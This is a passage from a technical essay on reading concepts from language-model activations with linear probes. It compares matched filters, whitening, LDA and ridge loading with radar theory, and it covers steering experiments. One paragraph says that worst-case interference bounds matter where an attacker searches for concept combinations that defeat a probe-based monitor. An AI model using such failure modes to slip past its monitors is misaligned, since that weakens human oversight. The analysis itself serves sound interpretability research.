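The proof uses the fact that the inner product of two random directions has mean zero, variance 1/n, and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with that variance. Since the signs are random, the contributions of k active concepts partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of at most √(k/n). The probability that one readout's interference exceeds ε is therefore at most 2exp(−nε²/2k), and the probability that this happens in any of the M readouts is at most M times that. In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and the interference grows in proportion to k, so keeping it below ε takes a width proportional to k² instead of k.

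If a fraction α of the tolerance ε is reserved for noise, (1 − α)²ε² replaces ε² in the formula, and the noise can be at most of order αε/√(log M). This limit falls slowly as the layer stores more concepts, because there are more readouts that could fail.

Vompa checked the theory on 40,000 simulated inputs for each combination of settings, with up to 24 active concepts, 512 to 4,096 stored concepts and 64 to 512 dimensions. When failures were rare, a Gaussian estimate of the interference closely predicted how often they occurred. The formula for n is somewhat conservative by comparison.

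### A million concepts in 4,096 dimensions

This example uses n = 4,096 and a million concepts with random directions. Every active concept has strength 1, there is no noise, and a concept is read as active when its matched filter's score exceeds 0.5. The Gaussian estimate gives the following results.

| Active concepts, k | Standard deviation of the interference | False detections per input | Active concepts missed per input |
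|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 | 22 |

Performance drops sharply over a narrow range. Going from 50 to 200 active concepts doubles the standard deviation, which puts the threshold 2.3 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.5. A Gaussian variable is about 4,000 times as likely to exceed the threshold at 2.3. The list of detections is 94% correct with 50 active concepts, but contains about 60 false detections for each true one with 200.

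A better linear readout would hardly change these figures. With 244 concepts per dimension, decorrelation would reduce interference power by only about 0.4%.

For k = 50 active concepts and a failure probability of 0.01, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 7,600 dimensions, and the Gaussian estimate gives about 6,300. A layer with 4,096 dimensions is too narrow by either standard. At that width, the formula guarantees 26 active concepts and the Gaussian estimate allows 32.

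These failure probabilities are the chance that at least one of the million readouts fails. For a single readout, M drops out of the logarithm, and a width of about 2,100 is enough for the same k and failure probability. At n = 4,096 with 200 active concepts, each readout still has a d-prime of 4.5 and an AUROC above 0.999. Its false-alarm rate is 1.2%, which amounts to 12,000 false detections over a million concepts.

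Many language models rescale activation vectors to a fixed length before using them. Vompa points out that this leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. However, it changes the effect of a fixed threshold. If the length is always √n, the interference has a standard deviation of about 1 whatever k is, and an active concept scores about √(n/k), or 9 with 50 active concepts and 4.5 with 200. A threshold of 4.5, half the score of an active concept when 50 are active, would miss half of the active concepts on inputs with 200.

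### Why the worst case and the typical case agree

Random directions illustrate both results. In the layer of 4,096 dimensions, a typical direction has an overlap of about 0.07 with each of its eight closest neighbours among the million, for a total of 0.56. An input with only those eight concepts active therefore causes a false detection in that direction's readout, although readouts in this layer usually work with 40 concepts active. Such inputs exist for most concepts, but the probability that eight randomly chosen concepts cause a false detection in a given readout is below 10⁻²⁷.

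The two widths are connected by the number of inputs that the guarantee has to cover. To cover T active sets instead of one, multiply the failure probability in Vompa's argument by T, which gives

n ≥ (2k/ε²) [ln(2M/δ) + ln T]

With k = 50, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, covering a trillion active sets takes about 18,700 dimensions, compared with 7,600 for one set. Covering every possible set of 50 out of a million takes about 225,000 dimensions. There are more than 10²³⁵ such sets, and the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln(M/k) + k, so the formula gives a width of order k² log(M/k), much like the bounds of Garg and colleagues. The extra factor of k comes from covering all the unusual combinations.

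Borobia and colleagues also point out that in results like Vompa's, the probability is over the random draw of the directions, whereas a trained layer has one fixed set. This matters little for random directions. If the active sets vary independently of the directions and 1% of inputs fail on average over draws, then at most one draw in ten has more than 10% failures. This bound doesn't carry over to a trained layer, because its directions depend on which concepts occur together in training. Training could separate concepts that would otherwise interfere, or it could align related ones. If "snow" overlaps by 0.2 with each of three other winter concepts, a text that activates those three gives "snow" a score of 0.6 even if it never mentions snow.

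The typical-case result applies to estimates of how often readouts fail on ordinary inputs, or how many concepts a layer could plausibly use at once. These estimates still need to be checked against the layer's actual overlaps and the sets of concepts that really occur. The worst-case result applies to claims that a readout will never fail, and to settings where someone can search for inputs that defeat a monitor, since an attacker needs only one of the rare combinations of concepts that cause failure. But it does not prove that an attacker can find text that activates exactly those concepts.

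### Decorrelating against the active set

Compressed sensing covers every input, like the result of Garg and colleagues, but needs a width proportional only to k, up to a logarithmic factor. One standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among all those that would produce the observed vector h. Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho established the main guarantees in 2006. If the directions are random, the width is of order k log(M/k), and there is no noise, the method recovers every set of k strengths exactly.

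Shi and colleagues stress that the number of concepts that can be active before a readout fails depends on the feature directions as well as the decoder. A sufficient condition for recovering the concepts' strengths is restricted isometry, which means that adding any small number of feature directions, weighted by their strengths, gives a vector nearly as long as the list of strengths. Two different sparse lists then cannot produce the same activation vector. Evenly spread directions do not guarantee restricted isometry, as the example of three directions in a plane shows.

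Why does a nonlinear decoder need so much less width? A fixed linear readout has to respond weakly to all M − 1 other concepts, because any of them might be active. Once a decoder knows which k are active, it can ignore the rest. Let A_S be the matrix of just the active directions. The decorrelator for those concepts is

x̂_S = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹A_Sᵀh

A decorrelating readout for the k active concepts exists whenever their directions are linearly independent, even if the layer stores a million others. For random directions in n dimensions, removing the interference reduces each concept's signal-to-noise ratio by a fraction (k − 1)/n. At n = 4,096, the loss is 1.2% with 50 active concepts, 4.9% with 200, and about half with 2,000. Each readout is linear once the active set is fixed, but the decoder as a whole is nonlinear because the active set depends on the activation h.

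The remaining difficulty is finding the active set. With 50 active concepts, matched filters with a threshold of 0.5 nearly always detect all 50, plus about three false ones. Without noise, a decorrelator for the detected concepts then gives a strength of exactly 1 to the real ones and 0 to the others.

With 200 active concepts, the same threshold flags about 12,000 concepts. This exceeds the number of dimensions, so no decorrelator exists for the whole list. But raising the threshold to 1 still finds about half of the active concepts, with only about three false detections. Successive interference cancellation can then remove much of the interference before the next search. Vompa proposes an iterative SAE encoder that makes repeated corrections in a related way.

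Radio engineers have also exploited the fact that few users are active. A conventional receiver has one matched filter for each registered user, which may mean thousands of filters even when almost everyone is silent. *Reduced-Dimension Multiuser Detection* (Xie, Eldar and Goldsmith, 2011) replaces these with a much smaller set of filters, deliberately putting the users into superposition. Each filter responds to a weighted mixture of the users' signatures, so every user has a short list of weights, one for each filter. The filters' outputs are the sum of the active users' lists, each scaled by that user's signal, plus noise.

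Two methods can recover the symbols. The first takes the inner product of the filter outputs with each user's list of weights, uses a threshold to decide who is active, and reads each active user's bit from the sign. The second is a form of successive cancellation that at each step takes the user with the strongest match. For a fixed number of active users and suitably random weights, both reach a low error rate with a number of filters that grows only logarithmically with the number of registered users.

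Compression increases the noise in their receiver because the noise enters before it. If the original signatures are orthogonal, going from 100 filters to 25 makes the noise variance in each output four times as large on average, while each user's list of weights keeps length 1. In a neural network, small errors in the concepts' strengths would grow in the same way if they arose before the layer added the concepts together, but noise that enters afterwards would not.

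Xie and colleagues choose the weights themselves, so the receiver has them exactly. But even rough estimates of feature directions can be useful for cancellation. If each estimated direction is off by 20 degrees and the errors are unrelated, subtracting the active concepts at their correct strengths removes about 88% of the power of their interference with other concepts. Further rounds of subtraction cannot reduce the remaining 12% without better estimates of the directions.

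## Which of these detectors is a linear probe?

A radio receiver starts with either a known signature or a training sequence. A linear probe starts with the equivalent of a training sequence, which is a set of activation vectors labelled 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it does not. The probe is a matched filter, an MMSE receiver or something between the two, depending on how its weights are computed from these examples.

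Let μ_1 and μ_0 be the average activation vectors with and without the concept, and let Δ = μ_1 − μ_0. Let S be the within-class covariance, which measures how the vectors scatter around the average of their own class. S takes the place of the noise covariance and includes the interference from other concepts. Let C be the covariance of all the vectors.

| Probe | Weights, up to scale | Detector |
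|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Δ | Matched filter with an estimated signature |
| Fisher's linear discriminant (LDA) | S⁻¹Δ | Whitened matched filter |
| Least-squares regression on the labels | C⁻¹Δ, the same direction as S⁻¹Δ | MMSE readout |
| Logistic regression | S⁻¹Δ, if both classes are Gaussian with covariance S | Whitened matched filter |
| LDA with a ridge term | (S + λI)⁻¹Δ | Whitened matched filter that assumes extra white noise of variance λ |

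None of these is a decorrelator, which needs the directions of the other concepts. When a decorrelator exists, LDA approaches it as the noise becomes small compared with the interference.

### The difference of class means

The simplest probe uses Δ as its weights. If the concept is the only systematic difference between the two sets of texts, everything else averages out and Δ is the feature direction a_i times the concept's average strength. The probe is then a matched filter whose signature is estimated from data.

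*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced this probe to interpretability as the "mass-mean probe". Marks and Tegmark used it to separate true statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", from false ones, based on LLaMA-2 activations at the end of the sentence. They wanted an alternative to logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, because the weights it learns may not point along the concept's own direction. If the direction of a second, independently varying feature overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference. This helps with detection, but the weights no longer point along the direction that represents truth.

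An estimated signature contains sampling error. Suppose the noise is white, the layer has 4,096 dimensions, and the true matched filter has a d-prime of 4. With 500 texts in each class, the error in Δ is about as long as the true difference, so the estimated difference points 45 degrees away from the true one. This lowers the probe's d-prime from 4 to 2.8 and its AUROC from 0.998 to 0.98. With 5,000 texts in each class, the angle is 18 degrees and the d-prime is 3.8.

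### Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression

The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed a different choice of weights in 1936. Fisher's criterion, as *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) sets it out, is the squared gap between the mean scores divided by the variance of the score:

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀSw)

This is the signal-to-noise ratio that the whitened matched filter maximises, with Δ as the signal and S as the noise covariance. The best weights are therefore S⁻¹Δ. Fisher's formula appeared seven years before North's radar report.

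Marks and Tegmark also use this version when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. They multiply the mean difference Δ by S⁻¹, and note that this is LDA and amounts to whitening the activations before projecting them. For texts from other sources, they use Δ alone because the interference may differ.

If a share π of the examples contains the concept, then C = S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. CS⁻¹Δ is then a multiple of Δ, by the same algebra that linked the whitened matched filter to the MMSE receiver for phones, so S⁻¹Δ and C⁻¹Δ point in the same direction. Least-squares regression of the labels on the activation vectors also gives C⁻¹Δ, up to scale, so a researcher who uses it to fit 0/1 labels is doing what Madhow and Honig's receiver does with its training bits.

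Logistic regression models the log-odds that the concept is present as a linear function of h. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the log-likelihood ratio is linear in h with weights S⁻¹Δ, so with unlimited data logistic regression finds the LDA direction. Marks and Tegmark prove this by first whitening the data.

The two probes can differ on other data. If the classes have different covariances, the likelihood ratio contains squared terms that no linear probe can represent, and the two methods may approximate it differently. Small samples matter more in practice. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate up to 4,097 vectors in general position, whatever their labels. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, and its direction moves toward the one with the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. LDA also has trouble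 with these data because S has no inverse.

The usual remedy for both is a ridge term. For LDA this means adding λ to every diagonal entry of S:

w_λ = (S + λI)⁻¹Δ

If S has an inverse, w_λ approaches the LDA direction as λ approaches zero, and turns toward Δ as λ grows because S matters less. A ridge penalty has a similar effect on logistic regression. When the penalty is heavy enough to keep all the weights near zero, the fit improves fastest along Δ, so the probe points along Δ. A logistic probe's regularisation setting, which researchers often choose by trial and error, therefore affects how closely the probe resembles a matched filter.

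The ridge family covers only the half of Guo's scale from the MMSE receiver to the matched filter, because S already contains the real noise.

### Concepts that occur together

The mean difference equals a multiple of a_i only if every other concept is equally strong, on average, in both sets of texts. Putting the additive model into the class means gives the general case:

Δ = m_i a_i + [sum over all j ≠ i of δ_j a_j]

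Here m_i is the average strength of concept i in the texts that contain it, and δ_j is the average strength of concept j in those texts minus its average in the others. A phone's bits are unrelated to those of other phones, so a training sequence gives the receiver an uncontaminated signature. But concepts in text tend to occur together, so a mean-difference probe for "Christmas" will also contain some of the directions for "December" and "snow".

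This contamination differs from interference between overlapping directions because it occurs even if all the directions are at right angles. It also differs from sampling error, since collecting more texts does not shrink it. Small contributions from many concepts can add up. For example, if all strengths equal 1, and 100 concepts orthogonal to concept i and to one another each occur in 55% of the texts with concept i and 45% of the texts without it, they turn Δ 45 degrees away from a_i.

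Take two concepts, A and B, with orthogonal directions and strength 1 when present. B occurs in 80% of the texts with A and in 20% of the others, and the noise has variance 0.01 in every direction. The mean difference is

Δ = a_A + (0.8 − 0.2) a_B = a_A + 0.6 a_B

so the mean-difference probe responds to B 0.6 times as strongly as to A. Within each class, A does not vary but B does, with variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The within-class variance is thus 0.01 along a_A and 0.17 along a_B, and LDA divides each component of Δ by its variance:

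w = (1/0.01) a_A + (0.6/0.17) a_B = 100 a_A + 3.5 a_B

The whitened probe responds to B 0.035 times as strongly as to A. The table gives the noise-free scores, with both probes scaled so that each gives A a score of 1.

| Text contains | Mean-difference probe | Whitened probe |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The mean-difference probe seems excellent on texts like those in the training set, with an AUROC of 0.9997. It is weak only on texts with exactly one of the concepts, which make up a fifth of each class. With the threshold halfway between the class means, it misclassifies 4.3% of those texts, while the whitened probe misclassifies fewer than one in a million. If B is twice as strong as usual, a text with B alone scores 1.2 on the mean-difference probe, which is higher than a text with A alone does.

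Whitening reduces the response to B only because B varies within each class, as noise does. The method does not use the fact that B is a different concept. With noise variance σ², the whitened probe's response to B is 0.6σ²/(0.16 + σ²) times its response to A, which is 0.23 times for σ² = 0.1 and 0.52 times for σ² = 1. When A is hard to read directly, B is useful evidence for it, and the best detector for the training texts uses that evidence. The relative response to B also rises if A's own strength varies. If half of the texts contain A, with strengths spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the within-class variance along a_A rises to 0.05 and the relative response to B rises from 0.035 to 0.18. A probe that uses B as evidence for A becomes less accurate on texts where the two are no longer correlated.

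A trainer who knows about B can remove it from the mean difference by choosing texts in which B is equally common in both classes. Marks and Tegmark did something like this. In a set of statements that place cities in countries, the true ones name closely associated places, such as Beijing and China, so a feature for close association could be mistaken for truth. Adding "not" to every statement reverses that correlation, and a probe trained on both sets cannot rely on it. Training on both improved accuracy on other datasets, though much of the gain for the city statements came from a single test set that also contained negations. The result for statements about numbers is better evidence, since adding "smaller than" to "larger than" helped on test sets with quite different content.

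### The best probe and the best steering direction

Researchers also use concept directions to steer models. They add a multiple of some vector, often a probe's weights, to a model's activations while it runs, hoping to make it behave as if the concept were present. Marks and Tegmark found early evidence against using probe weights this way. They shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary, trying to make the model treat them as true. On a scale where 1 means full success, a logistic probe trained on the city statements scored 0.13 and the mean difference scored 0.77, although the two had classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. The mean difference also did better in most comparisons on the larger LLaMA-2-70B, but usually by much smaller margins.

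That comparison covers only two directions. Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), tested the whole ridge family w_λ in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They read the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. They computed the directions on about half of the examples and tested them on the rest.

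Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At λ = τ, the measured covariance and a white one with the same total variance get equal weight. They tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so S had no inverse and the lower end of this range is not true LDA.

Pushing harder along a steering direction also disturbs unrelated predictions. To compare directions fairly, they measured each one's effect at the strength that shifted the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by a fixed small amount. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in how much more likely the true answer is under the model than the highest-scoring false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones after the prompt "Overall, the experience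 was".

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | λ/τ of the best probes | λ/τ of the best steering directions | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 1 to 3 | 316 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 1 | 100 to 316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3 to 1 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
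| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1 | 10 to 32 | 1.00 |

The best probes lie near the middle of the family and have an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, d-prime falls from 2.5–2.9 to 0.3–1.7. The within-class scatter in these layers is evidently far from white, so a plain matched filter leaves much of the available signal unused.

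Steering works best closer to the mean difference in all six cases. The contrast between reading and steering is sharpest in Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness has an AUROC of 0.596, not much better than guessing, but steers more strongly than the direction at λ = τ. Reading and steering along the mean difference are still related. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat along mean differences for 36 behaviours and found that steering was more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were better separated along that direction.

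The separation between the best probes and the best steering directions appeared in most of Sadeghi and Becker's checks. They found it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept; the exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. They also found it when they rotated the activation vector toward the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where rotation reached the same side effect.

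The best distance to move toward the mean difference is less certain. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probes used long excerpts from the reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, that advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts did the opposite. The mean difference lost two-thirds of its steering effect, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 30% more strongly, although the best steering directions still lay further along the family.

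The gap also seems smaller for a third concept, "unknown", for which the best probe direction steered 73% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference. This concept marks trivia questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. Steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer.

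### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same distinction when they decode brain activity from electrodes or scanners. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A brain-computer interface needs an accurate filter, but a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, because a filter can give large weights to places where the signal is absent.

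Their main example has two channels and resembles the earlier case of correlated noise. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel carries information about the class. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. LDA gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first even though it carries no signal. This raises d-prime from 3.0 to 4.6.

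To recover the pattern from a filter w, Haufe and colleagues look for the vector a that best predicts the measurements from the filter's own score, so that what remains is uncorrelated with the score. Regressing each entry of h on w·h gives

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

For LDA, Cw is a multiple of Δ, as noted above, so the pattern is Δ, while the filter is S⁻¹Δ. In the two-channel example, the pattern correctly points along (1, 0). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same result to remove "suppressor variables", inputs that help a classifier only by cancelling noise. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish filters from patterns in language models and note that the two coincide when the covariance is the same in every direction.

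The two ends of Sadeghi and Becker's family are therefore a filter and its pattern. Sadeghi and Becker use Haufe's formula to explain why steering favours the mean difference. Steering makes a concept appear in an activation vector by adding what the concept's presence normally adds, which is the pattern. A filter also contains components that only cancel other signals. In the French example from the beginning, the readout (1, −0.75) cancels the dog direction. This readout equals a_1 − 0.47(a_2 + a_3), so steering with it adds "written in French" and subtracts "mentions a dog" and "about music", even from texts that contain neither.

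Sadeghi and Becker tested this explanation by using it to predict how well each direction steers. If only the part of a push along Δ changes behaviour, the effect should be proportional to the strength of the push times the cosine of the angle between the direction and Δ. Near the best probes that cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The prediction placed the best steering directions in the right part of the family in all six cases. The predicted effects were too low throughout for Gemma, where much of the mean difference seems to help with neither reading nor steering.

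The pattern is not always the feature direction. In the example with A and B, the filter is nearly pure a_A, and Haufe's formula turns it back into a_A + 0.6 a_B, restoring the contamination that whitening had removed. The pattern is the better estimate of the feature direction when directions overlap but concepts occur independently, while the filter can be better when directions are orthogonal but concepts occur together. In that second case, the filter should also steer better. In the example, a push of length 1 along the whitened probe raises A by 0.999, compared with 0.86 for the mean difference. In the truthfulness results, however, the mean difference mostly steers better. This suggests either that the probes there differ from the mean difference mainly because they avoid interference, or that concepts that accompany truth also help to change the answer.

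With several readouts, each pattern depends on all of them. If V is the matrix of readout vectors and C is the covariance of the activations, the patterns are the columns of CV(VᵀCV)⁻¹. When there are as many independent readouts as dimensions, C cancels and the pattern matrix is the transposed inverse of V, so a full set of n decorrelators determines all n feature directions exactly. Garg and colleagues draw an example with "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap, but each concept's readout is at right angles to the other's direction. In superposition there is no full set of decorrelators, so the patterns have to come from data, as a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions do.

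### Changing coordinates

The angle between a filter and its pattern depends on the coordinates. If we replace every activation vector h with Th, where T is an invertible matrix, feature directions and patterns change from a to Ta. A readout w must become T⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of T times w) to keep its scores the same. With T = S^(−1/2), which whitens the activations, the pattern Δ and the filter S⁻¹Δ both become S^(−1/2)Δ. After whitening, the best direction for reading is therefore the direction of the mean difference.

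Park, Choe and Veitch used a similar idea in 2024 for the last layer of a language model. The model scores each next token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with a vector for that token. The difference between two token vectors, such as those for "queen" and "king", is therefore a readout for the concept that distinguishes them. To find the matching direction to add to the activations, they defined a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), this inner product converts a concept's readout into its direction in activation space. One version uses the inverse covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as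 a change of coordinates that multiplies the token vectors by a matrix and the activation vectors by its transposed inverse. In the new coordinates, the same vector can be used to read a concept and to steer it. The method resembles whitening, but its covariance is computed from the vocabulary's token vectors, whereas S is computed from activations on texts with and without a concept.

Two language models also use different coordinates, so moving a probe from one to the other requires a different rule from moving a steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of their models on neutral text. They moved steering directions with the map from the first model to the second, and probes with the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. Gemma's mean differences steered the other two models 62% to 81% as strongly as those models' own mean differences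 when moved with the direction rule, but hardly at all when moved with the probe rule. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC under the probe rule and at most 17% under the direction rule.

Under the right rules, probes generally transferred better than mean differences. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe, while mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. However, AUROC changes little near its ceiling. Measured by d-prime, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and they kept the larger share in nine of the 12 cases. Part of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

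## When does whitening make a probe more reliable, and when less?

If the within-class covariance S is known, the whitened probe S⁻¹Δ is never worse than the plain mean difference Δ. But researchers must estimate S from a limited number of activation vectors and then invert the estimate. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, S has about 2.7 million separate entries, while Δ has 2,304. Errors in the estimate of S can hurt the probe more than whitening helps it. Even an accurate estimate describes activations only on the kind of text it was computed from.

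### How inversion magnifies errors

Suppose the noise is white with variance 1, so whitening has nothing to correct. Each eigenvalue of S is the variance along one of its principal directions, so every eigenvalue equals 1. An estimate of S from K activation vectors will have some eigenvalues above 1 and some below by chance. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, gauge this spread with a 1967 result by Marchenko and Pastur. When n and K are both large, the estimate's eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √(n/K))² to (1 + √(n/K))².

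| Vectors per dimension, K/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | unlimited |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 |

Multiplying Δ by S⁻¹ divides its component along each principal direction of S by that direction's eigenvalue. With two vectors per dimension, the direction with the smallest eigenvalue gets nearly 12 times its proper weight. Its variance is that low only in this sample, so on new texts its noise enters the score with the same excess weight. An overestimated eigenvalue does less harm because it can only reduce the weight of a useful direction. If K is smaller than n, some directions have no measured variance, and S has no inverse.

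### The Reed-Mallett-Brennan rule

Radar engineers ran into this problem with antenna arrays that had to learn the interference around them. Reed, Mallett and Brennan (1974), in *Rapid Convergence Rate in Adaptive Arrays*, were concerned that slow learning limited the practical use of such arrays, especially those with many adjustable weights. A rule for how many samples a whitened matched filter needs is now named after them. Besson (2021), in *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis*, derives the rule by assuming that the signal's direction is known exactly, the noise is Gaussian, and the K samples are independent and contain no signal.

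The share of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio that the filter keeps is then

ρ = 1 / (1 + u/v)

where u and v are independent chi-squared variables, with n − 1 and K − n + 2 degrees of freedom. The first grows with the number of directions in which the weights can go wrong, and the second with the number of samples to spare. The average share is

(K + 2 − n) / (K + 1)

which equals one half at K = 2n − 3. The covariance S doesn't appear in the formula, so the loss is the same whether the noise is nearly white or extremely uneven. Besson works with the complex numbers of radio signals, but the average is the same for real numbers such as activations.

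For a concept with a best possible d-prime of 4 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the rule gives the following.

| Vectors used to estimate S | Share of signal-to-noise ratio kept | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 18% | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| 8,192 | 50% | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| 20,000 | 80% | 3.6 | 0.99 |
| 40,960 | 90% | 3.8 | 0.996 |

The rule also gives a rough test of whether whitening is worthwhile. If the plain matched filter, which needs no covariance, keeps a share f of the best signal-to-noise ratio, whitening with an estimated S does better only when K is larger than about n/(1 − f). The plain filter kept 22% in the earlier example with noise variances of 4 and 0.25, so in a large layer with equally uneven noise, whitening would do better above about 1.3 vectors per dimension. If the noise were nearly white and the plain filter kept 95%, whitening would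 need about 20 vectors per dimension just to match it.

Cheng, Chen and Song (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training*, prove that when K is large and S can be any covariance matrix, no method can guarantee a loss below about (n − 1)/K. Plain inversion already achieves this, so a cleverer method could not manage with fewer samples. If the interference comes from only J point sources, the unavoidable loss is at most J/K. This second bound relies on an evenly spaced antenna array, where a source's direction in the sky determines its whole signature. Feature directions follow no such formula. A weaker assumption may still help: a few strong concepts cause most of the interference, and the rest is white noise. Besson shows that a filter confined to the signal's direction and the few interfering ones then loses nothing, if those directions are known.

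Real activations probably need more samples than the rule suggests. Besson finds that the share kept is lower when the training samples have heavy tails, and activations probably have them because concepts are usually absent and occasionally strong. Neighbouring tokens also resemble each other, so 8,192 tokens from a few documents contain less information than 8,192 independent vectors.

### Diagonal loading and shrinkage

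The standard remedy is the ridge term λ of regularised LDA, which radar engineers call diagonal loading. *A Random Matrix--Theoretic Approach to Handling Singular Covariance Estimates* (2010) treats diagonal loading and ridge regression as the same procedure. Statisticians usually write it as a weighted average of S and a multiple of the identity matrix, (1 − α)S + αmI, and call it shrinkage. This is the same as S + λI up to overall scale, with λ = αm/(1 − α).

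Loading keeps the principal directions the same and makes their eigenvalues more equal. With two sample vectors per dimension and white noise, adding λ = 1 reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from 34 to 3.6. When the noise really is uneven, loading also hides some of the unevenness that whitening is meant to correct. The best λ therefore falls as the number of samples grows.

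Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 that sets α automatically. It minimises the expected squared error of the covariance estimate, which doesn't always give the most accurate probe. Their later version adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

### When the sample contains the signal

The Reed-Mallett-Brennan rule requires samples without the signal, but unlabelled text will usually contain the concept in places. A filter built from a covariance estimated on that text can suppress the concept it should detect. The filter minimises the total variance of its output while keeping a fixed response to the assumed feature direction. If that direction is slightly wrong, the filter can reduce this variance further by cancelling the true signal.

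Take a concept with strength 1 that occurs in half of the texts, so that its strength has variance 0.25, and let the noise be white with variance 0.0625. The best possible d-prime is 4. If the assumed direction is 20 degrees off, the plain matched filter still reaches 3.8. A filter that uses the covariance of all the texts instead has its weights 61 degrees from the true direction, and its d-prime is 1.9. More data doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes unlimited data. In general, an error of angle θ grows to an angle φ, where

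tan φ = (1 + p/σ²) tan θ

and p is the variance of the concept's strength. Stronger concepts suffer more.

With limited data, the filter suppresses some of the signal even if the direction is exact, because the signal and the noise are never perfectly uncorrelated in a finite sample. By Besson's formula, a filter trained on 2n samples in this example would keep about 17% of the best signal-to-noise ratio if the samples contain the signal, and 50% if they don't.

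Ordinary LDA and least-squares probes avoid the problem because they estimate Δ and the covariance from the same labelled texts. The total and within-class covariances then give the same probe direction, even when both are estimates. The problem can arise when the direction being whitened comes from a different source than the covariance, such as another dataset or an SAE's decoder.

Diagonal loading reduces the damage. In the example, adding λ = 0.25 reduces the error from 61 degrees to 33 and raises d-prime from 1.9 to 3.3. Oreshkin and Bakulev (2020), in *Optimization of loading factor preventing target cancellation*, recommend loading to counter both signal contamination and unstable inversion. They note that deriving the best amount requires strong assumptions about the covariance and how the signal enters the sample, so their algorithm instead searches for the amount that gives the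 highest measured signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio.

### Covariance errors in hallucination probes

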